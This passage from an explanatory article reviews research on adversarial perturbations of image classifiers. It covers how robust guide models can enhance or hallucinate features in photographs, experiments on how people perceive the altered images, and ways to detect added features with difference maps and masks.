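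Adversarial training shrinks these regions, though by less than one might expect. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks by altering random noise until the network gave a chosen category a probability above 90%. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images still produced nothing recognisable. One that withstood attacks on 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, the categories with its smallest regions, and mostly noise for the other categories. Robustness alone therefore does not guarantee visible features, at least when starting from noise. Enhancement is easier because it starts from a photograph that already contains outlines and shading.

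### Perceptually aligned gradients

Researchers call a classifier's gradients perceptually aligned when they follow features that people also find relevant to the category. The term also covers the ability to generate crude pictures of a category by following the gradient for many steps. This ability gives rise to hallucinated features.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the alignment by where natural photographs lie among all possible images. They picture them as a thin curved sheet, or manifold. A small move along the sheet turns one plausible photograph into another, perhaps with the antelope's head at a slightly different angle. A move off the sheet adds something that photographs don't contain, such as grain. The gradient *g* at any photograph splits into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it, $g_{\text{off}}$.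 Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes,

$$\frac{\text{average squared response to changes off the sheet}}{\text{average squared response to all changes}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

In a simplified example, images have only two values, and natural photographs differ only in the first. A standard classifier might have the gradient (1, 10). Following it changes the second value ten times as much as the first, and the second value accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the gradient's squared length. For a robust classifier with the gradient (1, 0.1), that share would be about 1%, and following the gradient would produce something close to another photograph.

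The theorem is close to a restatement, because the gradient already describes how the classifier responds to small changes. It is harder to explain why robust training should reduce the response off the sheet in particular, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the sheet to tell categories apart, so losing it reduces accuracy, while sensitivity off the sheet can be removed without that loss. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

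Their experiments support the argument. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to be increasingly robust. At first, the response off the sheet fell while the response along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, the response along the sheet also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared the classifiers' gradients with the directions in which an image generator would change a picture to make it more natural. The two were most alike at an intermediate level of robustness. Less robust classifiers kept the speckle, and more robust ones became insensitive to the differences between categories.

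This seems to conflict with the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that the invisible patterns are useful because they occur in real photographs, but the conflict may depend mostly on where the edge of the sheet is drawn. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the sheet with a network that compresses images to their main directions of variation. The compression would probably discard a pattern along which photographs differ by a third of a brightness level, and the pattern would then count as off the sheet even if it helped to identify the category.

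An aligned gradient can also point to the wrong part of the picture. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the category, from the distractor, the part that doesn't. A perfect classifier's gradient would be confined to the signal. But they note that with a large and varied set of categories, the background may also be informative, leaving no distractor. Among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, dry grassland is some evidence for an antelope, so a guide model's gradient may strengthen the grass.

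*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives a different reason for preferring robust guides. A standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy or cross-entropy loss. Adversarial training makes this harder because it computes its attacks from those gradients. The argument is weaker for raw logits. Adding the same function *h*(*x*) to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the adversarial loss, but it adds the gradient of *h* to every logit's gradient. In the L-WISE objective, *h* cancels out when α = 1 but remains when α = 0, the setting for the animal photographs. The antelope logit could therefore in principle rise for reasons unrelated to antelopes, though the recognisable results suggest that this matters little in practice.

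### Choosing a guide model

Talbot and colleagues compared six guide models on the animal photographs, all with a pixel budget of 20. Four were the ResNet-50 networks of Gaziv and colleagues: the standard one and three robust ones, trained with perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10. People named the right animal more often when the network trained at 3 guided the enhancement than when those trained at 1 or 10 did. The standard network's perturbations had a negligible effect.

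This matches the intermediate peak that Srinivas and colleagues found, although three training budgets are too few to locate a peak precisely. It also matches an earlier result from Gaziv and colleagues, who found that a training budget of 3 worked best for disrupting people's recognition of a category.

The fifth guide was a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix makes a network somewhat more robust without adversarial training, but enhancements from this guide did not significantly improve recognition.

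The last guide, XCiT, is a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into square patches and processes them together. Perturbations guided by an adversarially trained XCiT improved people's recognition about as much as those guided by the robust ResNet-50, so visible features do not depend on one network design. However, perturbations from vision transformers typically contain a grid that follows the patch boundaries. To reduce this grid, Talbot and colleagues averaged each gradient over ten randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly blanked-out copies of the image. XCiT also needed twice as many steps as ResNet-50 to reach a similar effective perturbation size.

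The grid shows that some of a perturbation's content comes from how the guide is built rather than from the category or the photograph. It is not a hallucinated feature as defined here, because it is not evidence for any animal. Averaging over shifted copies weakens patterns tied to a fixed position on the grid, but it does not weaken a well-drawn extra animal, which moves with the rest of the picture.

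### What the objective leaves out

For the animal photographs, the enhancement objective is a single logit. ResNet-50 produces it by averaging evidence over a 7 × 7 grid of positions:

$$L(x) = b + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} e_p(x)$$

Here $e_p$ is the evidence for the category at position *p*, and *b* is a constant. Each position draws on a wide area of the image that overlaps with its neighbours' areas, so the 49 terms are not independent. But the average gives them all equal weight, so horns in an empty corner can raise the logit as much as horns on the antelope's head.

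The objective doesn't require the evidence to correspond to the scene. An ImageNet label names a category but not the number of animals, so a classifier isn't directly trained to score two antelopes lower than one. Only the perturbation budget ties the result to the source image, and it limits the total change whether that change thickens a horn or adds a new one.

Whether the procedure strengthens the existing antelope or starts another depends on how the score rises with the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two places in a photograph match an "antelope" pattern, a real antelope with strength 3 and a tuft of grass with strength 0.5. Suppose also that a given amount of budget can raise the strength equally in either place.

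If the score is half the sum of the squared strengths, the gradient at each place equals the strength there. The gradient is 3 at the real antelope and 0.5 at the tuft, a ratio of 6 to 1. Steepest ascent divides the change in proportion to the gradient, so nearly all of it goes into exaggerating the animal already there.

Now suppose each strength *m* passes through a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), before the score adds them up. The curve flattens as the match gets stronger. Its slope is 0.045 at the antelope's strength of 3 and 0.235 at the tuft's strength of 0.5, so the same small increase in strength raises the score about five times as much for the tuft. Improving an antelope that already counts almost fully therefore adds little to the score, and turning the tuft into another antelope adds more.

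The difference grows over many steps. The table follows the gradient until the tuft reaches a strength of 3, matching the original antelope. It also includes a logistic curve shifted by 2, so weak matches count for less.

| Score | Initial pull, antelope against tuft | Antelope's strength when the tuft reaches 3 | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squares | 3 against 0.5 | 18 | 15.2 |
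| Sum of logistic curves | 0.045 against 0.235 | 3.75 | 2.6 |
| Sum of logistic curves, shifted by 2 | 0.197 against 0.149 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

With the squared score, producing a second antelope takes nearly six times as much budget as with the plain logistic curve, and by then the first has become grotesque. The shifted curve favours the real antelope at first but still produces a second one with little budget, because improving the first soon yields diminishing returns. The initial gradient therefore does not reliably predict the final picture.

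The scores also differ at a strength of zero, where there is no resemblance at all. The squared score has no slope there, so following the gradient cannot start a new feature, whereas the plain logistic curve is at its steepest. Only experiments can show which score a real network resembles, and the answer may vary from one photograph to another.

#### DeepDream

The best-known early example of this process is DeepDream, a program that Google engineers made public in 2015 and that became famous for filling clouds and landscapes with eyes and dogs' faces. DeepDream uses a network trained to classify photographs, and alters an image to strengthen whatever one of the network's internal layers already responds to. A common version of its objective applies the squared score from the illustration to that layer's activations.

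This score favours strong matches, but DeepDream still hallucinates. A cloud contains no real dog, so the strongest match is a faint, accidental resemblance. The program amplifies it over many steps, with no fixed limit on how much the pixels can change, until a dog's face appears. Because the original resemblance was too weak for anyone to notice, the result looks the same as if the program had invented an object.

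DeepDream usually runs on standard networks, whose gradients ordinarily produce speckle. To avoid this, it processes the image at several sizes and shifts it between steps. Both techniques favour larger patterns over pixel-sized ones.

#### Where the changes fall

Some evidence suggests that robust guides tend to alter features already in the image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared the locations of large gradients with the edges in a photograph. In robust networks, large gradients coincided strongly with edges. In non-robust networks, they tended to fall in flat areas, though this tendency was weaker. The difference appeared even when both kinds of network highlighted the same object. Training a network to align its gradients with edges also made it more robust, giving it 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training.

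If the largest gradients lie on edges, the first steps of an enhancement should mostly sharpen existing outlines. But grass and rocks have edges too, and one of those edges could become the start of a leg. The gradients of the unaltered photograph also can't show where later steps will change the image.

The average map of changes in L-WISE is similarly inconclusive. The changes are concentrated near the centre, which Talbot and colleagues took as a sign that enhancement mostly alters the photograph's main subject. That is plausible, but an extra antelope beside the real one would also be fairly central, and a few additions near the edge would hardly show in the average.

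### Generation and masking

A perturbation that looks like noise may still contain a recognisable shape. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for such shapes by averaging perturbations from many networks. They reasoned that each network's perturbation contains its own noise and only some of the relevant features, so averaging should cancel the noise and piece together the features.

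The study used 270 networks and 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 categories. For each photograph, the researchers made ten slightly noisy copies, computed a perturbation for every copy with every network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Most of their tests used untargeted attacks, which work like disruption.

The averages showed outlines of the original objects, such as a shark or a frog, with light and dark reversed. Adding a reversed copy of a feature to a photograph suppresses the feature by lowering its contrast, which Menn and colleagues call masking. To test how recognisable the shapes were, they switched light and dark back, divided the 200 perturbations into four sets and showed each set to twelve people. Choosing from 20 category names, people identified the original object 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This test covered only one attack method.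 For perturbations from a single network, the researchers tested recognition with another classifier instead of people, and it did no better than chance.

The shapes also affected the networks' accuracy. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, perturbations from a single ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of other networks from about 81% to 63%, while the averaged perturbations reduced it to 13%. Changing only the area inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to 32–37%, while changing only the background reduced it to 61–69%, even though the background was larger.

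There is much less evidence for new features. Menn and colleagues call it "generation" when a perturbation adds features of another category, and they saw this mainly in targeted attacks. In one of their two ImageNet examples, a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gains orange fur and eyes and more pronounced stripes. In the other, a hen perturbed towards "cock" gets a larger, redder crest, brighter feathers and a green patch below the head. They did not ask people to identify the generated features.

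Some of these changes exaggerate existing features, such as the hen's crest. The green patch is a better candidate for a hallucinated feature. A clearer case comes from handwritten digits, where the averaged perturbation for a "1" contained a blurred "4", although the attack did not target any particular digit.

Averaging across the 270 networks makes masking easier to detect than generation. The original object is in the same place for every network, so its reversed copies add up. A new object could appear in many places and forms, so the different versions would blur together or cancel out. Menn and colleagues make a similar point about turning a car into a snake, and chose closely related pairs of animals for that reason. The weakness of generation in these averages is therefore weak evidence of how often a single robust guide produces something new.

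Menn and colleagues also suggest that visible features help explain why networks could learn from the mislabelled photographs used by Ilyas and colleagues. That would require the perturbations to contain visible parts of the target category, and two pictured examples are not enough to establish this. Menn and colleagues' explanation of adversarial training is more convincing. Adversarial training tends to shrink a network's gradients, which removes noise that does not help accuracy and spreads the weights more evenly. If two pixels always have the same value, weights of 1 and 0 give the same score as two weights of ½, but the even split has a norm of 0.71 instead of 1. Across a whole object, this more even weighting would turn scattered dots into a continuous shape.

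### Making the changes realistic

Even a robust guide can produce smeared or distorted animals. One remedy is to combine the classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Given an image *x* with noise of strength σ, the model estimates a clean version *D*(*x*, σ). The difference between the two shows how to make the image more like a natural one, a direction known as the score:

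$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image among natural images with that amount of noise. By Bayes' rule, the direction towards a natural image of category *y* is the sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first direction and a classifier supplies the second. A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. To make one, a program can add noise to the source image and then remove it in small steps, following both directions at each step. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* credits Kawar and colleagues with proposing in 2023 to use a robust classifier for the second direction, so that the changes it contributes are already visible.

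*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) also aims to keep counterfactual images natural, but does so by measuring distance with the internal responses of robust networks rather than pixel differences. It then looks for short paths between images under that measure. It justifies this choice of measure with Srinivas and colleagues' explanation for aligned gradients.

An image can be realistic without being faithful to the source image. The first term of the equation rewards an image for looking like any photograph, and a photograph of two antelopes is as realistic as a photograph of one. The source image appears in neither term and serves only as the starting point, unless the programmer adds a separate penalty for moving away from it.

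The added noise can also erase real features. For example, a dark wing dot that covers 28 pixels and is 0.1 darker than the wing, or about 25 brightness levels, is easily visible. With noise of strength 0.5 at each pixel, the average over the dot varies by 0.5/√28 ≈ 0.09. The dot's contrast is now barely larger than this random variation, so the diffusion model has to rely largely on what it has learned about moths to decide whether to draw a dot, much as scanner software does when it fills gaps in its measurements. Less noise preserves more of the source image but leaves less room to change it.

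A diffusion model is therefore good at removing the smears and extra legs that would make a viewer suspicious. It is less likely to remove a well-formed added object, such as a second antelope, and may make it more realistic by adding a shadow.

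## What people see in the altered images

A second antelope added to an image can mislead only viewers who notice it. Even they may take it for a flaw in the picture, although spotting alterations is a separate skill. Most experiments have recorded only which category a person picks from a short list. A change in that choice is good evidence that the person perceived something the perturbation added, but much weaker evidence of what they believe the photograph showed.

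### Faint influences on judgement

Early researchers mostly assumed that adversarial perturbations had no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They optimised each perturbation against ten classifiers at once, each behind a filter that blurred the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. In most conditions, each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, that would allow an ℓ2 norm of up to 49, well above the budgets of 20 and 30 in the later studies with robust guides.

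Thirty-eight people saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the perturbation pushed the image towards the wrong answer than when the photograph was unaltered or the same perturbation was applied upside down. Because the upside-down perturbation led to fewer mistakes, a general loss of image quality cannot explain the whole effect. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people did worse on the perturbed images than on the unaltered ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the upside-down controls.

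Another condition offered no correct answer and used slightly larger perturbations, of up to 40 levels per value. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They picked the perturbation's target category more often than chance for all three pairs of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage). The perturbation must have carried some information about the category that human vision can use, but a slight preference between two wrong answers could have arisen without anyone seeing a dog in the image.

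People with unlimited time generally still named the right category. Elsayed and colleagues concluded from this that the perturbations had not turned the images into pictures of something else, and that the hurried viewers had made mistakes. They recognised that this argument would fail for perturbations strong enough to change unhurried judgements too, because human labels could no longer serve as the standard.

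A follow-up study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels per value. In the experiment most like enhancement, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards its own category and the other away from it. When asked which looked more like that category, such as a cat, they chose the version perturbed towards it about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. The effect was reliable but small, and people could have shown it without being able to identify any cat-like feature that only one picture had.

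Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found much closer agreement between people and networks. They showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". People picked the network's label 74% of the time when the alternative was a random label from the same set. In another experiment, the researchers asked people "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels. Nine in ten participants matched the network more often than chance.

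Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed the meaning of this agreement in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that it was weak and varied widely between people and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection, noting that colour alone might lead people to choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob. When people had to pick between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", 91% still favoured the first, though only 71% of the images showed the effect.

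In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people could see traces of another digit in an altered image without believing that the writer had meant that digit. The experiment used 100 handwritten digits, altered so that a network misclassified them, for instance labeling a 4 as a 7. People normally still read such a digit as the original number. But when asked which other digit the network had classified it as, 89% of participants chose the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

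### When people report a different animal

Robust guide models produced much larger effects. Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes normally rest on one spot, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing. Participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine labelled buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), which changed places on every trial.

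Some wrong answers in any online experiment come from inattention. To estimate how many, Gaziv and colleagues included ten trials per session that showed only a blue circle or triangle. Errors on these gave each person's lapse rate γ, the share of trials on which they answered at random. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate of choosing a category, the corrected rate is

$$p = \frac{\hat p - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

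as the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* explains. The mean lapse rate was 4.9%, at which an observed rate of 57.6% becomes 60%. The correction is therefore too small to account for the main results.

At a pixel budget of 30, disruption led people to choose a category other than the source image's about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect at the same budget. People were still less sensitive than networks, and typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to reach the same rate of disruption. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second robust network, trained separately from the guide. Using the guide itself would have been unfair because the procedure could use its gradients, which nobody can calculate for a human brain.

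At a budget of 20, the rate of disruption was roughly stable for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. In Elsayed and colleagues' results, by contrast, people with more time generally recovered the right answer. Because 800 milliseconds is long enough for about four glances, haste is an unlikely explanation for the disruption. More probably, the altered image no longer contained enough of the original animal to recognize.

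Targeted modulation is better evidence than disruption that people see new features, because disruption could work by erasing an animal without adding anything. At a budget of 30, people shown images altered using the guide model named the chosen target category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Gaziv and colleagues also used the same budget to blend in a real photograph of the target category, and this had no measurable effect. A budget of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, so a bird blended in this way is only faintly visible.

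The effect did not depend on the source images being familiar to the guide model.

| Source images | How often people named the target |
|---|---|
| Standard test photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The rate for noise may be the highest because noise contains no real animal to compete with the target. This rate is also the best example of how a category choice can overstate what people see. Gaziv and colleagues note that pictures made from noise often look unconvincing for some target categories. When viewers choose from nine buttons, a few feathery strokes may be enough to make "bird" the best available answer, even for someone who would never have said "bird" unprompted.

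A similar doubt applies to their experiments with two targets at once, such as frog and bird. Success would mean that each animal got about half the answers, and the results were often close to this split. Gaziv and colleagues thought the budget made the guide combine the two sets of features instead of placing two animals side by side. But an even split could arise because every viewer saw a creature that was part frog and part bird, or because half of them saw a frog and the other half a bird, and button presses alone cannot show which.

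In another test, they perturbed images towards animals outside the original nine categories, including koalas, octopuses and zebras. They did this by moving the guide's internal response towards its average response to 60 photographs of the new animal. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often on average.

Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because a model that matched human vision better might find effective perturbations that ResNet-50 missed. They take the 60% rate to suggest that perturbations can make a typical photograph look like several other categories, but not all of them. They also leave open which of these changes look the same to everyone and which affect only some people. That matters for hallucinated features, since one learner might see an extra animal where another sees a bush.

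### When the right animal becomes easier to recognise

In enhancement, the expected answer is the true category, which people already give for most clear photographs. So Talbot and colleagues made the task harder by showing each image for only 17 milliseconds. Each of their 62 participants saw 288 images and chose among 16 kinds of animal. The images were a shuffled mix of unaltered photographs, enhancements at four perturbation budgets, the output of three ordinary enhancement tools, and deliberately disrupted images.

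Enhancement raised accuracy from 75% on the unaltered photographs to 84% at a budget of 20, removing more than a third of the errors. The benefit grew with the budget but seemed to level off towards the top of the range.

The three ordinary tools had no significant effect. Two were algorithms that correct contrast and lighting, and the third was the "Auto" setting in Adobe Photoshop Lightroom. All three changed the photographs more than the guide model did, with average norms of 43, 106 and 26. A general increase in contrast therefore does not fully explain the benefit, which must have come from what the guide's perturbations depicted.

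Talbot and colleagues divided the photographs into four groups by the guide's initial logit for the true category, then compared people's accuracy on the originals with their accuracy at a budget of 10. Accuracy improved more on the harder images, those with a low initial logit. Some of this difference is inevitable, because people cannot improve on images they already recognise every time. The rest could be because enhancement made a faint animal clearer, or because it added a clearer animal beside the faint one.

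Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and a hallucinated pair of horns would help them answer correctly as reliably as a real pair, so they had no reason to care which they saw. The experiment is good evidence that people perceived something useful in the enhanced images within a single brief glance, but it does not separate the effect of exaggerated features from that of hallucinated ones.

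### How well guide models match human vision

A guide model adds whatever features raise its own score, so people will see those features only to the extent that they use similar ones. Recent evidence suggests that the features used by people and models only partly match. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which robust classifiers disagree and asked people which classifier was right.

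The researchers used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from a list of numbers. They adjusted those numbers with a search procedure until one robust classifier confidently labelled the picture a lion, for example, and another labelled it a race car with equal confidence. They made 1,008 such pictures using four classifiers and eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for each picture they saw, without a time limit, and each picture received ten judgements.

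Viewers largely agreed with each other. The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' answers matched viewers' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This rate was no higher for pictures on which all ten viewers agreed, or for answers that viewers marked as certain.

These figures don't show how human-like the classifiers were as a group. For every picture, the two classifiers gave opposite answers, so each human choice had to agree with exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers had to be about 50%. A single classifier could still have scored well above that. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that shared people's judgements scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures made to target it. None of the four real classifiers came close, so none was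 clearly more human-like than the others.

Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer estimate of the general mismatch. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the classifiers' agreement with people exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people's agreement with each other. The classifiers that best withstood attacks did not agree with people noticeably more often than the others did.

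Reznik and colleagues do not think this contradicts the large effects reported by Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a classifier's outputs only close to natural photographs. The four classifiers were trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels per pixel value, or a norm of at most about 6, but BigGAN's pictures can be far from any photograph. A classifier can be sensitive to many of the same changes as people are around real photographs and still categorize images differently elsewhere.

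Enhanced photographs lie between these two situations. A budget of 20 is more than six times as large as the perturbations that the animal guide was trained to resist, but far less than the distance to an unrelated photograph. The guide's classifications of the added features should therefore match what viewers see in many cases, but not all. A patch that the guide classifies as a horn might look like a stick to a person, or like nothing at all. Such mismatches would also help explain why people needed larger perturbations than a second robust network did.

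#### Effects in the brain

Recordings from monkeys show that a perturbation can strongly affect the visual system without adding an obvious new feature to the image. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) implanted electrodes in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects.

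On the first day of each experiment, the researchers recorded the responses of about ten sites to thousands of natural images and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict them. Overnight, they used the fitted network to perturb new photographs to try to raise activity at one chosen site, or in a chosen pattern across several, without changing other activity. They tested the altered photographs on the same sites the next day.

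The intended change in a site's response was typically 2.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the site's normal responses to different photographs. This is a large effect, since the whole usual range is about 4σ. At one site, unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second, while the altered ones averaged 514. The network generally predicted larger changes than the researchers measured, much as robust networks are more sensitive to perturbations than people are.

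The altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different patterns of activity in this region may correspond to similar experiences. If so, an unusual neural response to an enhanced image would not by itself show that the viewer had seen a hallucinated feature. However, the researchers did not measure what the monkeys perceived, and they targeted patterns of activity without requiring the altered images to resemble any category. The recordings support using robust networks to influence the visual system, but they cannot replace asking viewers what they see.

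### What viewers could be wrong about

Targeted modulation and enhancement can mislead people in different ways. If modulation makes a photograph of a dog look like a bird, a viewer who answers "bird" has described the altered image reasonably well but is wrong about the source image, and the answer reveals the error. If enhancement adds a second antelope, a viewer who answers "antelope" is right about both images. The viewer may still be wrong about how many antelopes the source image contained, but the answer doesn't reveal this because the question didn't ask for the number.

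| | Dog modulated towards "bird" | Antelope enhanced as "antelope" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely answer | Bird | Antelope |
| Does it fit the source image? | No | Yes |
| Possible false beliefs about the source image | It showed a bird | It showed two antelopes, or horns of a different shape, or no buffalo in the background |
| Would the answer reveal them? | Yes | No |

The L-WISE recognition test could also have missed errors about the kind of animal. Its "antelope" category combined three ImageNet categories, so if enhancement had given one kind of antelope the horns of another, "antelope" would still have been the correct answer. Similarly, "fish" would still have been correct for a fish with an extra fin.

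A short calculation shows how little the accuracy figure constrains the number of hallucinations. Let *h* be the share of trials in which the viewer notices a hallucinated feature. Let $p_1$ be the accuracy in those trials and $p_0$ the accuracy in the rest. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = (1-h)\,p_0 + h\,p_1$$

At a budget of 20, *A* was 0.84. If hallucinated features made no difference to recognition, $p_0$ and $p_1$ would both be 0.84, and *h* could be anything from 0 (no hallucinations at all) to 1. If they produced the entire benefit, accuracy without them would be the 0.75 measured on unaltered photographs. Accuracy with them might be 0.95 (an invented figure), in which case *h* would be (0.84 − 0.75)/(0.95 − 0.75) = 0.45, meaning that viewers noticed a hallucinated feature in nearly half of the trials. The published result is consistent with both cases.

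More direct questions would show more precisely what viewers see. Researchers could show the source image to one group and the enhanced image to another, then ask both how many animals they saw. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second reported two antelopes, the perturbation would account for the 35-percentage-point difference. Similar questions could cover the number of wing spots on a moth, the shape of an antelope's horns or the presence of other animals. Free descriptions or drawings would be harder to score but would catch features the researchers had not thought to ask about.

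Counting would still show only what people perceived in the altered image. To find out whether the image misled them, researchers would also need to ask what they thought the camera had recorded. The two answers can differ, as they did for the people who could find a 7 in a handwritten 4.

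## Detecting added features

Subtracting the source image from the altered one shows exactly which pixels changed. Working out whether a change added a feature or only strengthened one is harder, because that depends on the shapes in the two images. Someone who has only the altered image must rely on whether it looks plausible.

### Difference maps

Talbot and colleagues printed two comparisons beside their example moths. The first was a difference image, which shows the change at each pixel magnified five times. The change would otherwise be hard to see, because a budget of 8 spread evenly changes each value by only about 5 of the 255 levels. The second was a heat map, which is redder where enhancement had changed the picture more.

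A heat map of this kind takes four steps:

1. Subtract the source image from the altered image.
2. Square the differences and add up the three colours at each pixel.
3. Smooth the result by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so that scattered specks merge into patches.
4. Rescale the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

If *G* stands for the smoothing and *c* runs over the three colours, the value at pixel *p* is

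$$D_p = \Big(G * \sum_c \delta_c^2\Big)_p, \qquad M_p = \frac{D_p - \min D}{\max D - \min D}$$

Each step after the subtraction loses information. Squaring removes the sign, so darkening and lightening look alike. It also widens the gap between strong and weak changes. If the procedure changes one antelope by 0.4 and draws a fainter one with changes of 0.1, the second appears only about 6% as strong as the first after squaring, and a reader could easily miss it.

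Smoothing a map of squared pixel changes weakens thin shapes more than broad ones. Suppose a line one pixel wide changes by 0.3 and a broad patch changes by 0.1. Gaussian smoothing with a standard deviation of 5 pixels leaves the middle of the line with 8% of its squared change, or 0.09 × 0.08 ≈ 0.007, while the patch keeps its squared change of 0.01. The line, which could be a new horn, now looks weaker than the patch even though it changed three times as much.

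Rescaling each map separately hides how large the change was. Making a perturbation ten times stronger multiplies every value of *D* by 100 but leaves *M* unchanged. Two photographs altered by perturbations with norms of 2 and 20 could therefore have identical maps. Using one scale for all the maps in a figure solves this.

No choice of scale would show what kind of change took place. A thickened horn, an extra antelope and an erased buffalo all appear as red patches. The map is useful for showing someone where to compare the two photographs.

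### Change outside the object

A single number is easier to compare across thousands of images than a map. To get one, researchers can outline the main object in the source image, by hand or with a segmentation program, which assigns each pixel to an object. The enclosed pixels form a mask. The share of squared change that falls outside it is

$$s_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\notin\, \text{mask}} \sum_c \delta_{p,c}^2}{\sum_{p} \sum_c \delta_{p,c}^2}$$

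A perturbation that uses its full budget of 10 has a total squared change of 100. If 36 of that lies outside the mask, the outside share is 36%. The outside part then has a norm of √36 = 6, and the inside part has a norm of √64 = 8. These norms add up to more than 10 because only their squares sum to the total.

The share of the squared change that falls outside the animal means little without the size of the mask. If the animal fills 40% of the frame, an even spread would put 60% of the squared change outside it, so a share of 36% shows that the perturbation is concentrated on the animal. But the change outside still has a norm of 6, which is enough to draw something, and the share doesn't show how that change is distributed. If it is confined to a patch of 56 × 56 pixels, it changes each value by about 16 levels, which could make a faint but visible outline. If it is spread over the whole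 background, it changes each value by about 5 levels and may not be visible at all.

The measure can also miss added features and count changes that add nothing. It misses a second dot on a moth's wing because the dot lies inside the mask. Blurred grass lies outside the mask and raises the share, although nothing new has appeared. Fading buffalo also raise the share, even though they are suppressed features.

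Small errors in the outline matter too. Around a round object with a radius of 50 pixels, a border three pixels wide covers an area equal to about 12% of the object's. Robust guides tend to have large gradients along edges, so much of the perturbation may fall in that border, and a slightly tight outline would count it as background. A looser outline avoids this but misses small additions right beside the animal. Colon or prostate tissue fills the frame, so there may be no object to outline.

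Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, used a similar check to repair classifiers that rely on spurious cues. Their method makes a counterfactual image and asks a "teacher" whether the features that really define the category have changed. If they haven't, the image keeps its original label and joins the training data, which teaches the classifier to ignore whatever did change. One of their teachers is a mask *M* with the value 1 where the defining features are and −1 elsewhere. It accepts or rejects an image according to the sign of

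$$\sum_i M_i \,|x_i - \tilde{x}_i|$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual image. The sum is positive when more than half of the total change falls in the right place.

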